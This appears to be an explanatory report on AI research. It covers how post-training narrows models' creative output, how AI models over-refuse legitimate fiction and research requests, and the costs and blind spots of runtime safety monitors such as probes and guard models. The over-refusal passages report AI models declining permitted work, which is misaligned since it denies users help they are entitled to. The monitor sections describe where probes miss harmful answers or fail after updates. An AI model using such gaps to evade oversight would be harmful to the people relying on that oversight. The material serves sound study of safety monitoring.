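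In small poetry contests, three of the 70-billion-parameter models each wrote five poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), and people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and it won one of the four contests for preference. Across the poems, preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Four topics and 60 poems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the pattern fits the formula: if the reward comes from people's preferences, training will favour pleasant poems but not original ones.

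Fiction shows a similar change over the course of a story. For *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the openings of human stories to four successive versions of one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written. The versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the stories were from *The New Yorker*:

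| Continuations of *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

"Unevenness" is the standard deviation of the jumps in meaning from one sentence to the next, divided by the average jump. It is high when a story stays on one thing and then changes abruptly. The final model's jumps are about as large on average as a human author's, but more regular in size.

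The final model also wrote in much the same way whatever kind of story it was continuing. Human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a free publishing site differed by up to 17.8 percentage points in their share of surprise and conflict, while the final model's continuations of those stories differed by 3.3 points. In three other model families, post-training also reduced surprise and conflict for every kind of story.

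Li and colleagues consider an objection an editor might raise, that the base model's writing needed toning down. Their figures don't support their first reply, that post-training overshoots and leaves the model further from human authors on these emotions than it was before. The base model has about 27 points too much conflict and the final model about 12 too little, while both are about 16 points off for neutral sentences. Their stronger reply is that professional editing produces the style of *The New Yorker*, and by their measure the final model's style is about twice as far from it as the base model's. They did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

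Matthews and Hamilton had 16 post-trained models write 1.13 million poems, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects, for *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026). Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. Other habits were specific to one model family. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Mistral's small models opened one poem in six with "in twilight's hush".

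The most frequent 1 per cent of words made up 46 to 62 per cent of the word occurrences in each model's poems, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25 per cent in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. The difference in collection size probably exaggerates this gap, because a very large collection contains many more rare words, so its top 1 per cent includes more words.

Matthews and Hamilton also found a long tail of unusual output. Even the model with the fewest rhymes used 3,794 different words in them. The models can therefore use a much larger vocabulary than they usually do, and some methods might get them to use more of it.

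### Whether the base model was already narrow

Post-training may only expose an existing preference if "time is a river" is the most common metaphor in the text that models learn from. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for this view. They repeated Jiang and colleagues' test on successive versions of OLMo and Tulu models and found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and reinforcement learning adding only a little. They left out base models, which need special prompts to answer at all, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or revealed it.

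To find out, they fine-tuned a base model themselves. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five subjects in the test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five subjects, the model settled on a favourite image anyway. They then added a single metaphor about each test subject and trained again:

- If the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the new metaphors.
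- If it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1 to 12 per cent.
- If it used a food, such as "time is a sandwich", the model didn't learn it, and 48 per cent of its metaphors about time still used a river.

The model did learn to favour the sandwich when the same example appeared five to seven times. So fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite, though this takes more repetition than strengthening an old one. Fortier and colleagues also found that base models converge in the same way on some prompts without fine-tuning.

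Post-training does remove some variety. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, and worded each request in 100 ways, from "drum roll" to "according to my calculations". The base models gave a different distribution for each wording. After supervised fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions were close to one that the base model had produced for one of the wordings. Later training concentrated the probability further on the same few choices.

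The two findings are compatible. The river image was always available, and rewording the request could produce others, but post-training removes much of the effect of rewording. For a publisher, rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to get a different story, but it therefore works less well with an assistant than with a base model. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Peter West is an author of both papers and of the earlier study with Potts. For open-ended tasks such as metaphors, 100 wordings weren't enough for Samanta and colleagues to identify the original distribution.

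The studies also disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. In West and Potts's hide-and-seek test, the large base model scored 51, a Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning scored 6, and the fully trained Tulu scored −34, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for about half the loss. Li and colleagues sampled several continuations of the same opening and found that most of the narrowing in style came with direct preference optimization (DPO). They also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than the original training text. The reward formula covers only the preference and reinforcement stages, so any narrowing during supervised fine-tuning needs another explanation, such as learning a single format for answers.

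Skobelev and colleagues question whether models are always too narrow. They measure variety by the "collision probability", the chance that two independent answers to the same request match. For the four story openings, this is the sum of their squared probabilities, and reward training raises it from 0.30 to 0.73. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of the human population it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

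On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four small assistants they tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

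$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where $C$ is the collision probability, $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ is the model's, and KL is the relative entropy between them. If the relative entropy is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore also match its variety.

This result shows that language models aren't narrow by nature. It doesn't apply to reward training, which has a different target. Even a model that reached the optimum in the formula would tell the rabbit story 85 per cent of the time.

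Not every reduction in variety from the base model is a loss. Li and colleagues' base model had six times the stylistic variance of human writing, so some narrowing brought it closer to human writing before further training reduced its variance below the human level. The loss in the largest commercial assistants is unknown because these before-and-after comparisons all use open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

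### How much of the loss is due to safety

A rule that only forbids unsafe stories should reduce variety only slightly. Suppose the teapot story is unsafe, and its reward drops so far that its probability goes to zero. If the other three stories have equal rewards, they keep their relative probabilities, and the effective number of openings falls from 3.6 to 2.9. Training on taste reduced it to 1.8 without making anything safer. This example is idealised because real safety training also affects requests that only resemble unsafe ones.

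The experiments suggest that much of the narrowing has causes other than safety. Fortier and colleagues brought out a model's favourite images by training it on 30 harmless metaphors, which mainly taught it a format. West and Potts link the pleasant, unoriginal poems to the preferences of the people who compare answers. Li and colleagues list four possible reasons for the flatter fiction, none of them about safety: annotators who reward convention, example answers written in businesslike prose, training on checkable tasks, and reward models that favour mainstream taste.

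But none of these studies isolates safety training. Each compares whole training stages, and a single stage may teach a model to be polite, to use bullet points and to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The fall in conflict from 47 to 7.5 per cent of sentences could come from safety training, since a model that has learned to avoid violence may avoid quarrels too. It could also come from learning to sound calm and helpful.

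A developer could settle the question by training the same base model twice, leaving the safety examples out of one run, and comparing the stories. A cheaper test would disable refusals as Yoon and colleagues did, but measure variety instead of helpfulness. Until someone runs such a test, it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between base models and assistants to safety training. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes alignment as a deliberate attempt to make behaviour uniform in some respects, and considers it understudied how to make AI safe without making it uniform in general.

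### Refusals of legitimate fiction

Safety training affects writers more directly when the model refuses to help. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training often makes models reject harmless requests that look unsafe, and that existing methods for reducing the problem explain little about why it occurs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Fiction often contains such wording, for example when a character in a murder mystery poisons someone or a con artist lies to a victim.

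In an example from *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026), a user asked how to write a compelling fictional story that may resemble a deception. The model declined to help mislead anyone, then offered to help with suspense plots and unreliable narrators, which was close to what the user wanted. After the researchers adjusted the model's attention mechanism, it gave advice on motives, dialogue and gradual revelation.

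None of these papers reports how often current models refuse legitimate fiction. The nearest figure concerns real events. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and on average the models refused 44 per cent of the requests. They usually refused because the descriptions were too graphic, even though the prompts explained that the work was research. Strong language, particularly one racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult. Crime fiction contains similar material, but the models might treat a story differently from an interview.

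Refusals are also repetitive. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason, and found that 72 per cent were identical. An older Llama model answered requests for explicit scenes with a stock refusal that offered help with "other creative story ideas". Newer models vary their refusals more and explain them, so a writer has some idea of what to change.

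Some writers may occasionally want an AI to refuse their requests. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), researchers showed 22 creative writers refusals of innocuous requests. The refusals were designed to make the writers think about when to rely on AI, and whether one could help depended on the writer's preferences and the situation. A writer who chooses such a tool opts into its refusals, unlike one whose murder scene triggers a safety rule.

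### Ways to restore variety

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that switching between several models adds less variety than one would hope. An editor who asks three companies' models for a metaphor about time may well find that all three compare it to a river.

Raising the temperature takes almost no extra computation. A temperature of 2 would bring the effective number of stories in the example back from 1.8 to about 3 if it applied only to the choice of opening, but it applies to every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. A wrong word with odds of 1 to 10,000 at a temperature of 1 has odds of 1 to 100 at 2. Over a story of 1,000 tokens, the expected number of these errors rises from one in every ten stories to about ten per story. Rios-Sialer cites evidence that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty.

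Min-p sampling limits the incoherence that high temperatures cause by excluding any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Jiang and colleagues tried it with a temperature of 2 and a fraction of one tenth. Similarity between responses still exceeded 0.8 in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent under the ordinary settings. They also object that users have to find and adjust the right method for each task.

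Verbalized Sampling changes the request instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Software then picks one at random, weighted by the probabilities the model wrote. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, but it uses about five times as many output tokens if only one joke is needed, and the written probabilities may not match the model's real ones.

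Verbalized Sampling's benefit may come more from asking for a list of answers than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for every answer, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities with the plain request, 87.2 per cent when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4, 93.8 and 89.3 per cent, in the same order. The questions had known answers, so Verbalized Sampling might do better on stories.

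West and Potts's experiment with random numbers suggests why lists work. When asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models covered the range much more evenly than when asked for one at a time, because they avoided repeats. A random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repeats, but the post-trained models' lists most often contained none. Avoiding repeats helps an editor who wants ten different openings and can ask for them all at once. It is less useful when a thousand families each ask for one story, unless the software generates a list for each family and keeps only one story from it.

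Developers can also change the training. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) builds its training pairs so that the preferred answer is both good and rare. Song describes other methods that give more weight to unusual answers, reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, or train on many valid answers to the same request. In the formula, these methods offset the bonus for familiarity. Users then get variety without doing anything, but the developer has to train the model again. The model may also earn the reward for diversity in useless ways, such as switching languages or padding its answers.

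*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method, MoDA, which tries to prevent this. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a different instruction of the form "You are role 3". The roles have no described personality. A reward model scores the answers, and each answer that passes a quality threshold earns a diversity reward equal to

$$d_i = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

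where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding and the minimum runs over the other five. Because only the nearest answer counts, five rabbits and a teapot would earn a substantial reward for the teapot alone. The threshold depends on how well the original model does on the same request. It is the lowest score among five of that model's answers, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and their highest score. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and mention of the role.

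The name comes from a test in which the model names a shade of blue 100 times. After training with MoDA, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 40 different shades, up from 18. On held-out requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, a measure of diversity in meaning rose by 265 per cent. MoDA scored 0.482 on this measure, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO tested. The average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points. The extra variety did not reduce accuracy on these tests, though training with a quality reward may have raised the scores by itself.

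MoDA lets the user choose when to ask for variety. A prompt without a role gets one ordinary answer, which is better for a question such as when Einstein was born. To get six different answers, the user sends the prompt six times with a different role each time, and pays for all six. The publisher could include roles when it asks for plots and leave them out when it asks for a spelling check.

This method uses a reward model to judge quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers, and found that reward models matched people less well where people disagreed. Original fiction is likely to divide readers, so a story that some families love and others find baffling could fall below the quality threshold, while six competent stories with different animals would pass.

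Training on human writing avoids the reward model. Skobelev and colleagues' theorem implies that a model fine-tuned on enough stories by the right authors should vary as those authors do. But someone has to choose the authors and obtain the stories, and the publisher would have to check that the new training hadn't weakened the model's safety. The evidence so far comes from surveys and code.

The remaining option is to go back to the base model, which wrote the most original poems in West and Potts's contests. West and Potts do not recommend releasing large, untested base models to the public, and in their experiment they had to keep generating poems until enough were the right length. A publisher could use a base model privately to draft openings, then have an assistant model or a person turn the best ones into stories. The publisher would pay for many drafts it discarded, and an editor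 would have to read the drafts before they reached children.

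## What does it cost to watch a model while it runs?

An editor who reads a base model's drafts before they reach children acts as a slow monitor. Software can do some of that work. Depending on the monitor, this can add anywhere from almost no computation to more than the model uses to produce the answer.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, using a model with 32 billion parameters. The chain wants to stop it from recommending a dangerous dose or helping someone plan a poisoning. From cheapest to most expensive, it could use any of these monitors:

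| Monitor | What it sees | When it runs | Does the customer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The chatbot's activations | Once on the question, or with every token | Hardly |
| Small guard model | The text of the question, the answer or both | Before, during or after the answer | Only if the chain holds the answer back |
| Large model | The whole transcript, with any reasoning and tool calls | Usually after the answer, or before an important action | Seconds, if the chain holds the answer back |
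| Pharmacist | Whatever the log shows | After an alarm, or before an important action | Minutes or hours, if the chain holds the answer back |

A monitor can add computation without adding delay. A guard model that screens the question before the chatbot starts answering delays the first word of the answer. If it instead checks the answer on separate hardware while the chatbot writes, the user may not wait at all, but the operator still pays for the extra computation.

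Checking the finished answer before showing any of it causes the longest wait, because the customer can't read the words as the chatbot writes them. If the answer takes ten seconds to write, the customer waits ten seconds plus the time for the check before seeing anything. Checking after the customer has read the answer avoids the wait, but if the answer gave the wrong dose, the customer may already have taken it.

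### Counting the operations

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses values the chatbot has already computed. Each layer of the network represents each token as a list of $H$ activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products, which takes about $2H$ operations. A high total suggests that the text is harmful.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, give approximate formulas for monitoring a text of $L$ tokens:

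| Monitor | How it works | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | Scores only the final token | $2H$ |
| Mean probe | Averages the activations of all tokens, then scores the average | $LH + 2H$ |
| Rolling probe | Scores every token, then takes the highest average over 16 in a row | $2LH + 2L$ |
| Attention probe | Scores every token and also computes how much weight each one gets | $4LH + 5L$ |
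| Text monitor with $P$ parameters | Reads the text with its own network | $2PL$ |

The attention probe needs about $4H$ operations per token because it computes two totals, one for the score and one for the weight. A text monitor needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

If a question and its answer total 1,000 tokens and $H$ is 5,120, the attention probe needs 4 × 1,000 × 5,120 + 5 × 1,000 operations, or about 20 million. A guard model with 8 billion parameters needs 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 16 trillion. By the same formula, the chatbot itself needs 64 trillion. The guard adds 25 per cent to the chatbot's computation, and the probe adds about 0.00003 per cent.

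The guard's computation, as a percentage of the chatbot's, is the same for long and short texts because it depends only on the ratio of the two models' sizes. The percentage rises sharply if the chatbot is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. An 8-billion-parameter guard would perform more than two and a half times as many operations as that chatbot.

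Checking an answer as it grows can also multiply the computation required. A guard that restarts from the beginning after every 100 tokens reads 5,500 tokens to check a 1,000-token answer, which takes 88 trillion operations. A guard designed for streaming stores its intermediate results and reads each token only once.

A monitor the same size as the chatbot doubles the total compute just by reading the text once, and adds more if it writes out its reasons. The monitor's compute grows faster with an agent, because the transcript gets longer with every tool call and the monitor may have to reread it before each important action.

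### When the activations are gone

The probe's advantage depends on reading the activations while they are still in memory. If the pharmacy chain has kept only the text, it must run the text through the 32-billion-parameter model again to recover them. This takes another 64 trillion operations, four times as many as the guard uses. A chain that rents its chatbot without access to the activations would have to run the text through a model of its own and probe that instead.

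In some of their experiments, Guan and colleagues trained probes on a 32-billion-parameter model, then used them to check the answers of smaller models by replaying each text through the large one. They note that this removed the probes' computational advantage. For one of the smaller models, with 14 billion parameters, the replay would take more than twice as many operations as writing the answer.

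The probes also became less accurate. Guan and colleagues measured accuracy partly by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The rolling probe's AUROC was 0.971 on the large model's own answers, 0.962 on answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.887 on answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model.

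### Measured delays

Counting operations understates how much a probe slows a model down, because a chip also takes time to move data and start each operation, however small. Even so, the measured delays are short for most probes.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe that reads three of a model's layers and scores every token for several risks. In tests on Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash model, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, the probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18 per cent when the server handled one request and by 0.45 per cent when it handled 32 at once. Running the probe on the prompt as well increased the average time to the first token by about 1 to 2 per cent, but at some loads the measurements varied by more than that.

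In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) timed safety classifiers on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and reported that a simple probe added about 4 milliseconds to an existing forward pass.

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached three kinds of probe to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and found that the probes differed in speed. The probes read the prompt at every layer and label it before the model starts to answer. For comparison, the researchers also screened prompts with separate guard models before passing them to Llama. They ran 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, one at a time. The F1 score combines the share of toxic prompts that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score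 is 100.

| Monitor added | Time per prompt (ms) | Peak GPU memory (GB) | F1 after training on ToxicChat | F1 after training on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Pooling probe | 29.7 | 6.5 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring probe | 30.9 | 6.7 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention probe | 40.3 | 7.0 | 84.5 | 72.9 |
| ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 | 8.0 | 82.2 | – |
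| WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 | 21.1 | – | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 | 22.8 | – | – |

The pooling probe takes an average or maximum across tokens and layers. The scoring probe learns which tokens and layers matter most, and the self-attention probe also compares tokens with one another.

The self-attention probe raised the time per prompt by 52 per cent, but only because the model wrote a single token in this test. The probe runs once, so its 14 milliseconds would add 0.14 per cent to an answer that took ten seconds. Llama Guard 3's 97 milliseconds would add about 1 per cent. For long answers, the guard's memory use therefore matters more than its delay. The guard more than tripled the memory required, so an operator might need a larger or a second GPU.

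### What a cheap monitor misses

The pooling probe was the fastest in Meyoyan and Del Corro's comparison, but also the least reliable. Its F1 score was 20 points lower when they trained it on different data from the test, while the self-attention probe's was 12 points lower. Real customers' questions will differ from any training set, so the 11 milliseconds that the pooling probe saves per prompt may not justify its larger drop in F1.

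The self-attention probe did slightly better than the guard models on ToxicChat. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that the guards differ in design and training data, so the comparison is only indicative. On a larger test, WildGuardMix, the probe scored 88.6 and the WildGuard model scored 88.9.

A monitor can look good on average and still be of little use at a threshold that an operator could tolerate. Llorente-Saguer compared monitors on clearly worded English prompts, setting each one's threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless prompts caused an alarm:

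| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Simple probe (average over 12 small models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard (another probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The probe's AUROC is only 0.012 below Llama Guard 3's, but it misses about 20 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 7 per cent for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma had the most parameters of the monitors compared, but did worst. The simple probe improved when Llorente-Saguer read the activations at the last token of a prompt in chat format, catching 90.8 per cent of harmful prompts on average across four small assistants.

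For monitors that read the answer, the timing of the alarm also matters. Guan and colleagues compared their probes with two text monitors, Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. On finished answers, both text monitors had an AUROC above 0.99, slightly better than the best probe.

The monitor the researchers had trained caught only 57.5 per cent of harmful answers while they were still in progress. Qwen3Guard, built for streaming, caught 94.8 per cent, and half of its correct alarms came within the first 3.4 per cent of the answer. The rolling probe caught 91.3 per cent, with half of its alarms in the first 14.3 per cent. In a 500-token answer, the typical alarm would come after about 17 tokens with Qwen3Guard and 72 with the probe. But the probe interrupted only 1.7 per cent of harmless answers, compared with 5.8 per cent for Qwen3Guard.

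A probe's quality also depends on the model it monitors. Ant Group's researchers compared SingProbe with three other monitors on free responses from two of their models. On the larger model, SingProbe had the highest F1 score, 64.5, and the next best monitor scored 59.6. On the smaller model, SingProbe scored 47.3, below the 58.5 of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The responses had no human labels, so the researchers scored each monitor against the majority vote of the other three.

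The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) as another monitor that uses a model's internal representations. Ant Group's researchers used their own version of Anthropic's method to train a probe on the same model and data as SingProbe. This probe, which is not the system Anthropic runs, scored 86.5 on labelled answers, compared with 87.3 for SingProbe. Both flagged about 0.01 per cent of harmless answers.

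Large general-purpose models did worse than the best small guard models on the same labelled answers. GPT-5.1 scored 78.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 74.3, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 86.0. Part of this gap may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful, because guard models learn rules similar to those behind the labels. The tests also used single answers, whereas a large monitor is more useful when the harm depends on how several steps fit together, as when an agent looks up a patient's address and then emails it to a stranger.

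A monitor that reads a chatbot's reasoning can sometimes flag a harmful answer before it begins, provided that the reasoning reflects what the model will do. Guan and colleagues tested this with 1,250 responses from a small reasoning model, which sometimes gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Text monitors given only the prompt did no better than chance. Adding the chain of thought raised their AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.67. A probe that read the activations from a replay of the reasoning reached 0.70, which is still too low for blocking answers automatically.

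### False alarms and the people who review them

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot answers a million questions a day, and 100 of the answers are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of those, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to review each alarm, the chain must pay for about 500 hours of review every day, or 63 eight-hour shifts. If the false-positive rate were 0.01 per cent, one pharmacist could review all the alarms in about nine and a half hours. A small change in the false-positive rate may therefore matter more to the chain's budget than the choice between a probe and a guard.

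Automatically blocking every flagged answer saves the reviewers' wages, but it leaves 10,000 customers a day without an answer to a legitimate question. Many of those questions would be ones the chatbot is meant to answer. For example, a parent whose toddler has swallowed some paracetamol needs to know what dose is dangerous, but a poisoner might ask a similar question.

False-positive rates from published tests may not hold for such questions. SingProbe flagged 0.08 per cent of harmless questions on average, but three of the five test sets contained only mathematics or programming problems. It flagged none of those, but flagged 0.25 per cent of a set of general instructions.

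Guan and colleagues used harder material, including safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. They set each monitor's threshold on a small sample, aiming for 5 per cent false positives. On the main test, Qwen3Guard's actual rate was 5.6 per cent, but the mean probe's was 19.0 per cent. The threshold-setting sample contained only 51 safe answers, so each false alarm added about 2 percentage points to the measured rate. An operator needs tens of thousands of harmless examples to check that a monitor achieves a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent.

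### Chaining cheap and costly checks

Operators can reduce these costs by running a cheap monitor on everything and a better one only on what the cheap one flags. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first flags a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + f c_2$$

If the pharmacy's probe flags 2 per cent of conversations and sends them to the 8-billion-parameter guard, monitoring takes an average of about 0.32 trillion operations per conversation. This adds 0.5 per cent to the chatbot's computation instead of 25 per cent. Only customers with flagged conversations wait for the guard, and a pharmacist sees only the cases that both monitors flag.

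The guard checks only what the probe flags, so it can't catch anything the probe misses. If the probe catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and the guard confirms 95 per cent of those, together they catch 85.5 per cent. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more but send more traffic to the guard. Using two checks reduces false alarms, though perhaps by less than multiplying their false-alarm rates suggests, because a harmless question, such as the parent's about paracetamol, may trigger both monitors.

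Ant Group's researchers built SingProbe-Med, a chain for medical advice in which the second step uses more compute and corrects the answer. A probe monitors a medical model with 100 billion parameters. When the probe detects a likely error, the system starts running a second copy of the model, trained to make typical medical mistakes such as wrong doses, and lowers the probability of tokens that copy favours.

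The medical model took 37.3 seconds per request on its own. Running both copies throughout took 60.9 seconds, or 63 per cent longer. The probe alone added an estimated 0.06 seconds. Running the second copy for only 64 tokens after an alarm would bring the total to an estimated 39.2 seconds.

The short correction worked nearly as well as a longer one. It removed the error from 24.3 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 25.0 per cent for the longer correction, although in about half of these cases the result was uncertain rather than clearly safe. It also spoiled 2.5 per cent of the answers that had been safe.

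The reported rates imply that the probe started the correction for about 83 per cent of the wrong answers and 27 per cent of the safe ones. With a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1 per cent, it would have detected only 12 per cent of the harmful cases. Even so, selective correction left the model's average score on a mathematics competition at 66.7, because the probe never triggered on those problems. Constant correction reduced the score to 60.0.

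### Building the monitor and keeping its records

A simple probe needs few training examples. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the fastest method computed the probe's weights in less than a millisecond. But Guan and colleagues used 20,000 examples for each probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations for each dataset, which they say would be too expensive with a guard model of several billion parameters.

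Choosing the examples requires care. In Llorente-Saguer's raw data, every harmful prompt from the main source ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark would have had an AUROC above 0.99 without learning anything about harm, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training the probes.

A monitor that checks an answer as the model generates it also has to learn where the harm begins, but most datasets label only whole answers. An answer might start with sound advice about reading the medicine packet and then state a lethal dose. If the developer marks every token in it as harmful, the monitor will learn to flag sound advice. For Qwen3Guard's streaming version, the developers generated several continuations from each point in an answer and estimated the risk from the share that turned out unsafe.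 This takes a lot of computation because a model must write and judge all the continuations.

SingProbe's training avoids that expense by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as risky. The opening of a harmful answer then has little influence on training, and the probe learns from harmless answers with the same opening that the opening is safe. To test the timing of alarms, Ant Group's researchers built a benchmark of 2,428 examples. They used other models to write and label the text, and manually verified only a core set of 210 examples.

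Because a probe depends on a model's internal representations, it may stop working when the developer changes the model. In one of Llorente-Saguer's tests, a probe made for the base version of Gemma 3 caught 17.5 per cent of harmful prompts on the post-trained version, at 1 per cent false positives. A probe made for the post-trained version caught 75.1 per cent. In the three other model families, the base version's probe lost at most 7 percentage points. A guard model reads only text, so an operator can move it between chatbots more easily than a probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro add that probes can fail silently on new kinds of harm, and that a full guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

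Storing records also adds to the cost. The text of a 1,000-token conversation takes up about 5 kilobytes, while the activations of just one layer, at two bytes per number, take up about 10 megabytes. For the pharmacy's million conversations a day, that would be 5 gigabytes of text or 10 terabytes of activations.

Both kinds of record may contain private information. Meyoyan and Del Corro recommend restricting access to stored activations and limiting how long they are kept, because activations may encode what the user wrote. If a probe runs live, the system can discard the activations and keep only the probe's score, but a pharmacist can't tell from a score whether an alarm was justified. For human review, the chain therefore has to keep at least the flagged conversations and let its staff read customers' questions about their health.

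### Watching continuously or auditing once

The pharmacy chain could audit the chatbot before release instead of watching every conversation. An audit can use methods too slow for live monitoring, and it doesn't delay customers. Suppose the auditors run 10,000 test conversations and spend three minutes reading each one. The tests use 1 per cent as much computation as the chatbot uses in a day. The reading takes 500 hours, as long as reviewing one day's false alarms in the earlier example, but the chain pays for it only once per audit.

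An audit covers only the version that was tested, and even a harmless-looking update can change the result. After Guan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, 5.8 per cent of the prompts in two standard attacks produced harmful answers. The share rose to 50.0 per cent after they trained the same model further on ordinary, harmless instructions.

Continuous monitoring restored most of the lost safety. When Guan and colleagues used the rolling probe to block flagged answers from the updated model, the share fell to 4.2 per cent, while the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers safely was equally effective and raised refusals only to 12.0 per cent, but each rewrite required generating a second answer. The probe gave its result only once the first answer was complete, so a live service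 using this method would have to hold back every answer until the check finished.

A chain that relies on audits has to repeat them after each update. If it relies on a probe instead, it needs a smaller audit of the probe itself, because an update can also make the probe miss harmful prompts, as happened with Gemma 3.

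## Must a model that people can understand be a weaker one?

A probe can stop working after an update, as the Gemma one did, because engineers attach it to a model that nobody designed to be understandable. Developers can instead build or train a model to be understandable from the start, but that constraint might make it less capable.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inspecting a finished model (post-hoc interpretability) from building one to be understandable (intrinsic interpretability). A model counts as intrinsically interpretable if it uses the parts that people can read to compute its output, so that changing those parts changes the output.

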